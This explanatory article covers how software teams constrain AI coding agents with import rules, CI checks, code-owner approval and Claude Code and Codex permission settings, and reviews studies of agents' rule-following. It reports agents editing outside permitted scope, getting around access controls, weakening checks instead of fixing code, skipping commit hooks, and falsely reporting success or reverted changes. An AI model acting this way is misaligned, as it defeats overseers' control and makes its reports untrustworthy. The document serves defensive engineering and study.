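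*Harness engineering for coding agent users* calls such messages "a positive kind of prompt injection". Prompt injection normally means an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. Böckeler considers sensors with these messages particularly powerful, but doesn't compare them with sensors that give bare messages. In the renaming test, the agent recognised the problem from a bare message, although the obvious repair was to undo the change.

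### Checks at the commit and the merge

A commit records a set of changes in the project's history. Git, the usual program for this, can run a script called a pre-commit hook before each commit and cancel the commit if the script fails. An agent that runs `git commit` sees the error in the command's output and can fix the code and try again. It could also skip the hook by adding the option `--no-verify`. The next section covers whether a team can stop an agent from skipping checks or editing the rule files.

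A team can run slower checks before a commit than after each edit. Angular Architects provides instructions for an agent to follow when a developer asks for a full check at that stage. The agent runs every test, explains the first failure, proposes a repair and waits for approval. The instructions forbid the agent to weaken a rule to make a check pass.

A developer or agent usually adds commits to the shared code by opening a pull request, a proposal that others can review. A continuous integration (CI) server then reruns the checks on a separate machine. If the team has made the structural check a requirement, the hosting service blocks the merge until the check passes. A required CI check applies to every pull request, even if local hooks are missing or switched off. The agent can find out why a check failed only if it can read the server's logs.

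Inferential sensors can also act at this point. OpenAI requires an AI security scan of every pull request and doesn't allow flagged changes to be merged, according to Tibo Sottiaux, who leads work on its coding agent Codex (龙, *Codex主管Tibo*, a 2026 Chinese news report). A model can look for problems that no import rule describes, but it can also mistakenly block sound code or let faulty code through.

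### OpenAI's codebase without hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI project that relies heavily on such checks. In late August 2025, a team started with an empty repository and decided that no person would write any of its code. Codex, at first running GPT-5, wrote all of it, including tests, CI configuration and documentation. After five months, the repository contained about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven by the end. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users.

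The program consists of business domains, such as the one for app settings, and each domain has the same fixed layers. Lopopolo writes that code may only depend "forward" along this sequence:

```
Types → Config → Repo → Service → Runtime → UI
```

This most likely means that UI may import Runtime but Runtime may not import UI, although read literally it could mean that Types imports Config and so on, until everything depends on the user interface. The accompanying diagram suggests the first reading. It has an arrow from a module of general utilities to another called Providers, and other modules normally import utilities, so the arrows most likely mean "is used by". The shop follows the same rule, since web may use orders but orders may not use web.

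Some concerns affect every domain, such as authentication, telemetry (data about how the program is running) and feature flags (switches that turn features on or off). A domain may use these only through Providers. In the shop, every page would get its login check from one shared interface, so a team could change the login system without searching every module for uses of it. Linters and structural tests reject any dependency outside the permitted set.

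Codex wrote these linters too, so a misunderstanding of the architecture could end up in both the code and the check unless a person notices it. The linters also enforce file size limits, naming rules and a standard log format. Their error messages include repair instructions, which Lopopolo describes as a benefit of writing one's own linters.

Lopopolo says companies usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. The team adopted it early because it expected strict boundaries to let agents work fast without gradually degrading the structure. Within those boundaries, the agents had a lot of freedom. For instance, they had to check the form of incoming data where it entered the program, but they could choose which library to use.

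The team first used a single large `AGENTS.md`, which failed because it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, a change similar to the one Angular Architects recommend. If agents still broke a documented rule, the team turned the rule into code.

None of this kept the codebase clean by itself. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Dependency rules can't catch much of this. For example, an agent that writes its own version of an existing helper function breaks no import rule. The team later wrote down general principles, including one to use shared helpers where possible, and scheduled Codex to look for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. People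 could review most of these pull requests in less than a minute.

The project also had few checks that could block a merge. When a test failed intermittently, the team often reran it later instead of holding up the change. People could review pull requests but didn't have to. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes much faster than people can examine them, so waiting loses a lot of time while corrections take little, but that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes are rare. The article doesn't list the checks that did block merges, so it's unclear whether a boundary violation could reach the shared code and stay there until a later clean-up.

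### How much the OpenAI case shows

The team estimates that it built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. It did not compare its work with that of people building the same product or of agents working without the structural checks. The case shows that a small team can build and use a large program this way, but not how much the boundaries contributed. Lopopolo also says that nobody yet knows how well the architecture of a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

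In an earlier memo, *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler adds that the measures concern internal quality and that the team doesn't explain how it verified the program's behavior. The last criticism is slightly overstated, since Lopopolo describes agents that start the application, reproduce a bug, fix it and record a video of the result. But the article gives no defect rates, so readers can't judge how well this worked.

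Better evidence about such setups is scarce. Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*. In almost the only proper measurement Zaninotto found, the same model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses, meaning the software and instructions around the model. Its success rate ranged from 68% to 88%. The harness can therefore affect success, but this measurement doesn't isolate the effect of structural checks. Sharma's ContextCov measures automatic enforcement of written rules, and a later section covers its results.

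### Later reports from OpenAI

In Latent Space's April 2026 interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said the repository had about 500 packages, far more than seven people would normally need, so that many agents could work at once without interfering with each other. Most human review, he said, took place after the merge. Before merging a change, an agent had to wait for reviewers and for the CI checks to pass, rerun or repair unreliable tests, and resolve conflicts with other changes. A person still had to approve a basic test of the application before each release.

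Build speed became more important once Codex could run commands in the background, because GPT-5.3 was less likely than earlier models to wait for slow ones. So the team rebuilt its build system to complete builds in under a minute. It also limited test output to failures, because text about passing tests only takes up space in the model's input.

At first the coding agent accepted every comment from the reviewing agents, and some changes were never finished. The team then told the reviewers to favour merging and raise only important problems, and let the coding agent postpone or reject comments. An agent can't postpone or reject a failed import check, which is useful unless the rule is wrong. One of the interviewers raised this concern about permanent rules in general, since whoever writes them may not have thought of the exceptions.

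The same group later built Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a project board. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, report that the number of merged pull requests rose sixfold on some teams within three weeks. That figure measures output, not structure or defects. Engineers could no longer correct an agent halfway through a task, and some results were completely wrong. In response, the group added more checks and instructions, including tests of the whole application, instead of fixing each result by hand. Engineers still handled ambiguous tasks that required good judgement by working directly with an agent.

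At a conference in November 2026, OpenAI's Brian Yang described a comparable approach, in which agents built ChatGPT's advertising product without human-written code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) lists safeguards including several layers of tests, isolated environments for the agents and batched reviews of pull requests. Yang still reported poor-quality code and unsafe actions by agents, and advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

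Teams with older programs have less guidance. Lopopolo's project began with an empty repository, and the interview includes a warning that its methods may not apply elsewhere. Böckeler compares adding such controls to an old codebase with running a code analysis tool on it for the first time and drowning in alerts. A baseline can keep existing import violations from blocking every change, but the agent will still find the old code when it searches for examples to copy. If three files in the shop already import the invoice table, the team should tell the agent not to copy them.

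## Can module boundaries limit which files an agent changes?

Module boundaries alone can't limit which files an agent changes. A dependency rule applies to the code that results from an edit, not to the edit itself. An agent could rewrite every file in the shop's billing module, and `lint-imports` would still pass if the new files imported only what billing may use. To limit the edits, a team has to set an edit scope for the task and enforce it by other means. Boundaries help the team choose a scope that is narrow but still wide enough for the task.

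### Scopes that exist only as instructions

The easiest way to set a scope is to write it into the prompt, for example "Only change files in billing". In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected many cases where agents ignored such instructions. They started with 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public reports filed by users, from 13 repositories, including Claude Code's. Three open-weight language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people then read these and confirmed 547 cases where an agent caused harm during ordinary work.

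The agent broke an explicit instruction in 221 of the 547 cases (40.4%), the most common type of failure. In 100 cases (18.3%), it got around an access control, such as a list of forbidden actions or the limits of a permitted folder. In September 2025, one developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without modifying any that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly reported that it had undone the change.

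Al Hasan and Biswas also counted unauthorised modifications by type of task, and found 155 in bug fixing and 155 in setup and configuration. These include changes to the surrounding system, and a broken instruction may not concern files, so none of the figures measures how often agents edited files outside a set scope.

The sample contains only reported failures, so it can't show how often agents leave their scope, or whether bug fixing is riskier than other tasks or just more common. The reports are concentrated in a few popular tools, date from January 2026 or earlier, and often omit the model version. Newer models may do better. Reports of agents losing track of earlier context and constraints fell from 22 in September 2025 to 7 in December, although Al Hasan and Biswas could not confirm the cause. Still, the cases are reason enough not to rely on an instruction alone to protect a file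 that must not change.

### Mechanisms that enforce a scope

| Mechanism | What enforces it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Path rules in Claude Code | the Claude Code program | before an edit |
| Read-only folders in Codex | the operating system | when a command tries to write |
| Blocked paths on GitHub | GitHub's servers | when someone pushes commits |
| Code-owner approval | GitHub's servers and a reviewer | before the merge |
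| Separate repositories | the agent's access rights | throughout the task |

**Permitted paths.** Anthropic's documentation explains that the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, not the model. Text in a prompt or in `CLAUDE.md` influences what the model attempts but doesn't change what the program allows. For a task in billing, the shop's team could use these settings:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
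    "deny": ["Edit(/shop/web/**)", "Edit(/shop/orders/**)", "Edit(/shop/db/**)"],
    "ask": ["Edit(/shop/billing/api.py)"]
  }
}
```

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Here it refuses edits in the other three modules and asks a person before it changes billing's public interface. An allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule, so the deny list has to name every closed module, and someone has to update it when the shop gets a new one. Claude Code also accepts rules named `Write`, such as `Write(/shop/orders/**)`, but never matches them against edits, so they don't protect the files.

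Path rules cover the built-in editing tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises in the shell, but not a script that opens files itself. Anthropic's sandbox covers such scripts by applying the limits to shell commands and every process they start. The operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox, so the boundary holds regardless of what the command does, according to the University of Vermont's documentation.

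**Read-only access.** OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Codex feature, still in beta, that gives each folder read, write or deny access. A profile for the same task could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "billing-task"

[permissions.billing-task.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "write"

[permissions.billing-task.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"shop/billing" = "write"
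```

In Codex, a more specific entry overrides a broader one, so the agent can write in billing but only read the rest of the project, including any module the team adds later. Read access is usually better than `deny` for the other modules, because the agent may need to read the code that calls billing. The operating system's sandbox enforces the profile for commands that Codex runs locally, and Codex won't run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the policy. Other tools connected to the agent have their own controls.

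GitHub can reject any push that changes a listed path, but only in private and internal repositories and their forks. The block applies to everyone without permission to bypass it, so it works for files that almost nobody should edit, but not for limits that change with each task.

GitHub's *About code owners* describes a `CODEOWNERS` file that assigns people or teams as owners of paths. If an administrator requires their approval, nobody can merge a pull request that changes an owned file until one of its owners approves. The agent can still edit the file on its own branch, so this mechanism only controls what enters the shared code.

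**Separate repositories.** If billing had its own repository, an agent with write access only to the orders repository couldn't change billing. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says that this agent, which works on tasks on GitHub's servers, can only change the repository named at the start of a task. The page also warns that the agent can still read and update files covered by content exclusions, a setting that tells Copilot to ignore certain files, so the setting can't limit which files the agent edits.

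### Which files does a change affect?

To choose a scope, the team needs to know which other code a change could affect. It can work this out from the dependency graph. Suppose the shop has these imports after an agent has built the clean version of the unpaid-invoices feature:

```
web/order_page.py    → orders/summary.py
web/invoice_page.py  → billing/api.py
orders/summary.py    → billing/api.py, db/connection.py
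billing/api.py       → billing/_tables.py
billing/_tables.py   → db/connection.py
```

For a set *C* of changed files, the affected set is

```
affected(C) = C ∪ { f : a chain of imports leads from f to a file in C }
```

A program computes it by reversing every arrow and running a reachability search from the changed files. Bazel's query language has a function for this, called `rdeps`. The shop gives these results:

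| Changed file | Files that import it directly | Files reached through those |
|---|---|---|
| `billing/api.py` | `orders/summary.py`, `web/invoice_page.py` | `web/order_page.py` |
| `billing/_tables.py` | `billing/api.py` | `orders/summary.py`, both pages in web |
| `db/connection.py` | `orders/summary.py`, `billing/_tables.py` | `billing/api.py`, both pages in web |

The search follows every import and ignores module boundaries, so a change to the invoice table reaches as far as a change to the public interface. The boundary does affect which files need editing. If the agent replaces the `paid` column with a table of payments, it has to adapt `api.py`, which reads that column. Nobody has to edit orders or web as long as the functions in `api.py` still work as before. The team should still rerun the tests for orders and web, because the change can affect them, though only through behaviour.

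If the agent instead changes a function's parameters in `api.py`, it may have to edit every direct caller. If editing `orders/summary.py` also changes the interface that web uses, the search has to continue. It stops wherever an interface stays the same.

The import rule makes billing a workable scope for the payments change. If the code contained the forbidden import, an agent confined to billing would break the order page and be unable to repair it.

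The affected set is only an estimate. It includes `web/invoice_page.py` even if that page never calls the changed function, so some tests run unnecessarily. It leaves out code that depends on billing without importing it, such as a report that queries the invoice table by name. The calculation also excludes few files when the changed module is at the bottom of the layers. In the example, a change to db affects every file.

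### Changed signatures and changed behaviour

An interface compatibility check compares a module's public interface before and after an edit. Griffe, for example, does this for Python packages. Suppose an agent fixes the missing ownership check in `unpaid_invoices`, the function that lets any customer read another customer's bills:

```python
# before
def unpaid_invoices(order_id): ...

# after
def unpaid_invoices(order_id, customer_id): ...
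```

The new parameter has no default value, so the existing call in `orders/summary.py` would fail. The check reports this as a breaking change, as it would a deleted or renamed function. Adding a function, or a parameter with a default, is normally compatible. Within a single repository, a type checker that covers the callers finds many of the same problems. The comparison is more useful when the callers are in other repositories and the team can't check them directly.

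The team can use the result to decide whether a scope is wide enough. If an agent confined to billing produces a compatible interface, the change needs no edits elsewhere. Otherwise, someone has to allow edits to orders and web as well, or ask for a different design.

A function can behave differently even if its interface stays compatible. Suppose billing now accepts instalments, and `unpaid_invoices` returns a half-paid invoice with its full original amount. The function's name and parameters are unchanged, so the check passes, but the order page asks the customer for too much money. The shop's functional test would pass too, because it uses only one paid and one unpaid invoice. The team would need a new test with a partly paid invoice to catch the error.

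Agents that work in parallel create another gap. While one agent adds the `customer_id` parameter, another may add a call to the old version in web. Each branch passes its own checks, but the code breaks when both are merged. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a "strict" setting for required checks that requires a branch to be up to date with the shared code before it is merged. The second change must then pass the checks again with the first change included, which takes more builds.

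### The case against narrow scopes

Many useful changes cross modules. An agent confined to either billing or orders can't finish the clean version of the unpaid-invoices feature, for example.

An agent in that position may still write code that passes the tests. Suppose the order page should show the tax on each unpaid invoice, and the agent may edit only the orders module. The tax function in billing is private. The agent can't import it or add it to `api.py`, so it copies the calculation into `orders/summary.py`. This breaks no import rule and stays within the agent's scope. When the tax rate changes and somebody updates only billing, the order page and the invoice show different amounts.

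A closed module can also lead to a fix in the wrong place. Suppose `api.py` doesn't subtract refunds, and a customer complains about the total on the invoice page. An agent that may only edit web can subtract the refunds there. That resolves the complaint, but orders still gets the wrong total. If someone later corrects billing, web will subtract the refunds a second time.

These objections show that a scope can make the code worse while every check passes. They are strongest when a team bases the scope on where a fault appears, because the cause is often in another module. An agent with read access to the whole project can look for the cause before the team sets the scope.

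Splitting the task solves many of the remaining cases. One agent adds `unpaid_invoices` to billing, and a second task uses it in orders. Even an incompatible change can be divided so that the program works after every step:

1. In billing, add a second function that takes `customer_id`, and keep the old one.
2. In orders, switch to the new function.
3. In billing, delete the old function.

This takes three pull requests instead of one, and the unsafe function remains available until the last one is merged. For an urgent security fix, the team may prefer to open both modules to the agent and make the change in one pull request.

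Teams can also let the agent ask for wider access. An ask rule in Claude Code pauses the edit until a person answers. If the person refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent can do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask, for instance before it leaves the sandbox.

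A prompt appears only if the agent attempts the edit, though, so an agent that copies the tax calculation never triggers one. The instructions should therefore say that stopping with a report such as "the fault is in billing, which I may not edit" is an acceptable result. Al Hasan and Biswas describe cases in which agents often made unauthorised changes or claimed success when they should have stopped, so this instruction may not be enough. They recommend permissions that vary with the task, and evidence, such as a list of changed files, for any claim that the work is complete. A reviewer who knows the scope can also ask why a change repeats code from a neighbouring module.

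### Rules, baselines and merge settings

An agent that can edit both the code and the rule that applies to it can make any change pass. Agents have sometimes changed or weakened checks instead of fixing the code; Al Hasan and Biswas classified 13 of their cases as masking a failure. This doesn't require bad intent, since an agent told to make a build pass may treat the import rules as just another file to edit. Even a justified exception to a rule affects more than the current task, because later changes can rely on it.

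The shop's team should therefore keep the rule files outside the scope of ordinary tasks and require a separate approval for them. A `CODEOWNERS` file could contain:

```
/shop/billing/    @shop/billing-team
/.importlinter    @shop/architects
/AGENTS.md        @shop/architects
/CLAUDE.md        @shop/architects
/.github/         @shop/architects
```

If the project stores a baseline, that file needs a line too, because adding an entry to it permits a violation, just as adding an exception to the rules does. The last line covers the files that define the CI checks, and `CODEOWNERS` itself if the team keeps it in that folder, as GitHub recommends. GitHub picks the reviewers from the version in the shared branch, so editing the file in a pull request doesn't change who reviews that pull request. But if the edit were merged without the owner's approval, the new list would apply to every later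 change.

The instruction files are on the list because one edit can change what agents do in many later sessions. GitHub advises companies to require human review for changes to `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and similar files, and not to exempt agents from checks that apply to people.

One owner's approval is enough, even when a line names several. This is a weakness for `billing/api.py` because a change there can affect three modules. Another GitHub rule can require approvals from up to 15 teams for the same path. The shop could require one approval each from the billing and orders teams, and add the web team with zero required approvals so that its members are only notified.

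Merge settings are stored outside the project's files. On GitHub, only administrators and people with a special role can edit them, so the agent's account should have neither that role nor permission to bypass the rules. Anyone with write access can normally report the result of a check, but the team can specify which app the result must come from. The team can also set GitHub to cancel an approval when new commits change what the reviewer approved.

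By default, Copilot's cloud agent can push to only one branch per task and can't approve or merge a pull request, and the person who requested the pull request can't approve it either. Otherwise, GitHub applies the same merge rules to the agent as to human developers.

The agent's own permission settings need the same protection. Claude Code treats its settings folder as a protected path, but one of its modes skips all permission prompts, including those for protected paths. An organisation can switch that mode off in managed settings, which individual users can't override. In Codex, a profile that extends the standard workspace profile keeps the `.codex` folder read-only unless the team explicitly changes this.

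Separate approval also slows down legitimate changes. An agent that fixes an old violation has to wait for a reviewer before it can delete the entry from the baseline, even though the deletion only makes the check stricter. If a rule is wrong, the agent can't finish until somebody corrects it. The agent can still propose the correction in a separate pull request, where the owners see the new exception without several hundred lines of other code around it.

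## How well do agents follow architectural rules that are only written down?

Agents seem to follow most written architectural rules, but few studies have checked this directly. Most experiments with written guidance count passed tests or measure code complexity, and neither result shows whether an agent obeyed a rule about imports.

### Rules that were false from the start

Ghimire and Damian searched the context files of thousands of open-source projects for dependency rules. A keyword filter produced 1,645 candidate sentences. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 identified 357 of these as dependency rules and translated them into folders and forbidden imports. Ghimire reviewed every translation. About half of the 357 were too vague to check, often because they named parts of the program that matched no folder. The rest gave 184 checkable rules from 115 projects. Of these, 126 restrict imports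 between a project's own modules, like the shop's rule about the invoice table, and 58 restrict the use of an outside library.

An ordinary program then compared each rule with the code as it stood when someone wrote the rule. It flagged 51 rules as already broken. Human review confirmed 33 of them, or 18% of all the rules. In most of the other cases, the check didn't match what the rule's author meant. The true share is probably higher, because a review of 40 rules that seemed to hold found 5 with violations the program had missed.

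Most of these violations came from older code. For 26 of the 33 rules, every offending import was in the project before its first context file. One project told agents not to import `encoding/json` in business code that already contained 107 such imports, and all 107 were still there when the study's data ended in early 2026. Another project, which was moving away from the interface library MUI, had 132 forbidden imports when it wrote the rule and 74 at the end. At the end, the program still found violations of 50 of the 51 flagged rules, although the typical observation period was only about two months.

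These rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. Context files are more accurate about where files and folders are. Ghimire and Damian also checked 41,090 file and folder references, and estimate that only 2.2% were wrong.

### Mixed signals

Suppose the shop's context file has a rule that only billing may import `billing/_tables.py`, but the three older files in the baseline still import it. When an agent working on the order page searches the project for "invoice", it finds three working files that break the rule, two of them in the module it is editing.

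If the code already contains three exceptions to a written rule, an agent could conclude that the rule is out of date, that it applies only to new code, or that a fourth exception would do no harm. A new colleague would probably ask which is right, but an agent may choose one without mentioning the contradiction. Existing code can strongly influence that choice. OpenAI's team found that Codex copied poor patterns already in the team's repository.

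Nobody seems to have measured which signal wins. Ghimire and Damian propose an experiment on exactly this question: whether agents follow the text, the code or neither when the two disagree. In the meantime, they advise teams to write down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The shop's context file could say:

```
Only billing may import billing/_tables.py.
Three older files still break this rule: orders/refunds.py,
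orders/history.py and web/receipts.py. We are moving them to
billing/api.py. Do not copy their imports or add new ones.
```

This list duplicates the structural check's baseline, so it goes out of date as soon as someone fixes one of the files. The team could instead tell the agent to read the baseline file, which stays accurate if the check rejects outdated entries.

### New violations in real projects

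Ghimire and Damian also examined 7,480 later commits that changed code covered by one of the rules. They counted a commit as agent-assisted if it had a visible trace of an agent, such as a line that names Claude as co-author.

| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits examined | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Commits that added a violation | 5 (0.29%) | 9 (0.16%) |
| Commits that removed a violation | 2 | 27 |

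Agent-assisted commits added violations about 1.8 times as often as other commits, but with only 14 such commits the difference is not statistically significant. A comparison within projects gave an odds ratio of 2.6, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a much higher rate for agents. The researchers roughly estimate that reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 54,000 commits. Some agents leave no trace, so their commits are counted with the others, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

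The low percentages don't mean that an agent breaks a rule only once in 350 attempts, because most commits give their author no reason to import anything forbidden. The history also omits any forbidden import that an agent adds and then removes before committing. Some of the projects also enforce their rules with a linter, so the written rules were not always the only thing preventing violations.

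### A new program with explicit rules

An experiment can give agents a task that makes a rule inconvenient to follow. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a task-management program with seven components. Separate services handled users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. These services had to communicate through an event bus, a component that passes messages between the others, rather than call each other directly.

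Canedo described this architecture in five formats with the same content:

- ordinary prose
- diagrams with a numbered list of rules
- a version that added OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web interfaces
- C4, a notation that divides a system into ever smaller parts
- TypeScript interfaces with explicit import rules

Each model ran three times with each format, for a total of 90 trials. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the results from 1 to 10 without being told which format the agent had received.

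| Model | Score with prose | Score with its best format | Gap between best and worst format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.50 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.83 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.25 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 6.92 | 2.42 |

The format hardly mattered for Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model by these scores. It seemed to matter more for weaker models, and Canedo concludes that structured descriptions partly make up for a lack of ability. But the gap between formats was slightly larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-5-mini, and more than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap came from one low average for the TypeScript format.

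Three trials per cell are also very few. Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.50, 8.75 and 7.25 in three trials with the same diagrams. With that much variation, two averages could easily differ by a point by chance. Canedo did not test for statistical significance and describes the finding as exploratory.

An automated check of imports measures more directly whether agents followed the rules. It found 4 violations in Sonnet's 15 trials and 18 in Haiku 4.5's. Haiku broke a rule in all three trials with the prose description. The check found no violations with the TypeScript format, which may have helped because an agent can copy the interfaces into its code. Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise implemented all 25 required web routes with the TypeScript interfaces, but only a third of them with the prose description.

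One feature caused trouble in every format. When someone comments on a task, the program has to notify the person assigned to it. The comment service doesn't have that person's identity, and it isn't allowed to call the task service directly. The shop's agent had a similar problem when it needed unpaid invoices that billing's public interface didn't offer. In some trials, Sonnet improvised workarounds or broke the rule without mentioning it. In the best trials, the router, which receives every request, passed along the missing information. An import check can miss some of the improvised workarounds, as a later section explains.

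### Guidance compared with none

Canedo ran three more trials in which Sonnet 4.6 received the list of features but no description of the architecture. These trials scored 5.08 on average, compared with 8.42 for the three trials with the prose description. The agents implemented every route and produced a working program, but none of them built an event bus. They put request handling and shared data in a flat structure instead.

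Part of this difference was inevitable, because the judge scored how well the code matched a design that the agents without the description had never seen. The average score for adherence to the architecture was 3.00 without the description and 7.67 with it. The comparison shows that Sonnet 4.6 didn't arrive at this design by itself and mostly built it when told to, but it doesn't show that the design made the program better for its users. The score for general code quality also rose, from 7.33 to 9.00. That score depends less on knowing the design, but it comes from the same six trials and from a judge assessing its own model's work.

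To test the judge, Canedo had GPT-5 rescore 30 of the 90 trials. The two models' overall scores correlated at 0.47, a moderate agreement, and neither model seemed to favour code from its own vendor. GPT-5 was more lenient, especially about whether the code obeyed the rules. Such disagreements probably can't explain a difference of three points, but they could explain much smaller differences between formats.

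### What structural requirements cost

Even if an agent obeys its rules, it may write a program that works less well. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measured this by having agents build the same server many times with different structural requirements. The server runs a blogging site with articles, comments and user profiles, and must always offer the same 19 endpoints (addresses to which other programs send requests). A test suite checks its responses with 291 assertions.

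| Level | Structural requirements in the prompt |
|---|---|
| L0 | none, apart from the web framework |
| L1 | a layered architecture or a particular database |
| L2 | two requirements, such as layers and a database |
| L3 | a layered architecture, a database and an ORM |

An ORM is a library that lets a program handle database rows as objects. Combining eight web frameworks with ten permitted sets of requirements produced 80 tasks. The layered architecture put request handling, business logic, data access and data models in separate folders, and allowed each layer to import only from the one below.

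On average, the more capable combinations of model and agent software had an assertion pass rate 30 percentage points lower at L3 than at L0. In the agent program OpenHands, for example, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 95.6% to 78.6%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next from 73.0% to 27.6%. Dente and colleagues presented the work at the COLM conference in October 2026. Their abstract there still gives the loss as 30 points, although Ghimire and Damian cite it as 27.

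Architectural rules account for only part of the 30-point drop. Dente and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one requirement. Requiring the layered architecture lowered agents' scores by 9.1 points on average, while requiring a SQLite database lowered them by 14.3 and a PostgreSQL database by 19.3. Adding an ORM lowered them by less than 2 points.

A required database adds work as well as structure. At L0, an agent can keep all data in memory, but with PostgreSQL it has to connect to a database, create tables and write correct queries. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, wrong queries and database errors made up almost half of the logic errors. The shop's import rules add no such work, so the 9-point figure is more relevant to them.

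Even that average hides large differences. Because of the cost, three of the models attempted only four tasks at each level. On those tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with the layered architecture than without it, whereas GPT-5.2 fell from 78.2% to 49.3%. GPT-5.2 also recovered from 27.1% to 48.0% when the prompt added an ORM, perhaps because the ORM made it clearer how the program should access its data. Four tasks per level are too few to establish how much a particular model loses.

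The agents mostly complied with the requirements. Automatic verifiers checked the code against each requirement, and a program that broke any of them scored zero. Removing this penalty changed no average score by more than 2.7 points, so nearly all of the loss came from programs that didn't work properly rather than from working programs with the wrong structure.

However, the architecture verifier checked only that at least three of the four layers had their own folders and that no lower layer imported a higher one. Code that handled requests could skip the business logic and import the data access layer directly, which the prompt forbade, and still pass. In the shop, this would be a page in web that imports db. The study can therefore show that agents produce roughly the right layers, but not that they respect every boundary.

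Dente and colleagues also tested agents on existing servers from which they had removed features. The servers already had layers, a database and an ORM, and the agents had to infer the conventions from the code. Only GPT-5.2 fully restored the missing features in at least half of its attempts. These tasks had no unstructured version for comparison, so they can't show how much of the difficulty came from the architecture.

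### Context files and passed tests

Real context files contain much more than architectural rules. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of whole files on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They worked with no context file, with one written by the project's developers, or with one generated by a model.

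Compared with having no context file, success rates on these tasks were 2.4% higher with the developers' files and 2% lower with the generated ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Generated files raised costs by 23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%, partly because the agents read more files and ran more tests. Results for generated files were similar on a further 300 tasks from projects without context files of their own.

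The agents followed many of the instructions. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Overviews of the codebase did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as successful if the tests passed. In the shop, both versions of the unpaid-invoices feature pass the tests. If a context file led every agent to write the clean version, the success rate would stay the same, and the cost would probably rise because that version takes more edits. The file would therefore look like a waste of money in an experiment that only counts passed tests.

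Agents' use of uv, however, doesn't show that they obey import rules. Running one command instead of another is easy, but the shop's import rule forbids the shortest way to finish a task.

Other findings about context files are mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions a study in which the files saved Codex agents time and tokens, but notes that the study did not control for how the text reached the agent. Ghimire and Damian review one study which found that prohibitions, such as not to refactor unrelated code, were the most helpful kind of rule, and another which found that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on.

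Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only what an agent can't learn from the repository, such as unusual conventions. The shop's import rule qualifies, especially while older code contradicts it, but a list of the shop's four folders doesn't, because the agent can see them.

### Structure after many changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether code gets worse as an agent keeps adding to it, which a single task can't show. The 15 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were given 36 problems divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements, without access to the previous conversation.

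They measured what they call structural erosion. Despite the name, this is not architecture erosion, since the agents had no intended architecture to depart from. It measures how much of a program's complexity is in functions that are already complicated:

```
mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10
          ÷ total mass of all functions
```

CC (cyclomatic complexity) counts the independent paths through a function's branches and loops. Suppose the shop's function for order summaries has 25 lines and a complexity of 16, which gives it a mass of 80. Ten other functions, each with 4 lines and a complexity of 2, have a combined mass of 40. Erosion is then 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. If agents keep adding refunds, tax and instalments to the first function, erosion rises even if they add no forbidden imports.

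Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts. Prompts that asked for better code lowered the initial level, by up to a third according to the paper's abstract and by up to 62% according to its detailed results, but the code still deteriorated as fast as it did without them. They also raised the cost per step by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points. The prompts gave general advice about quality, so the result doesn't show that agents' compliance with a specific import rule declines at the same rate.

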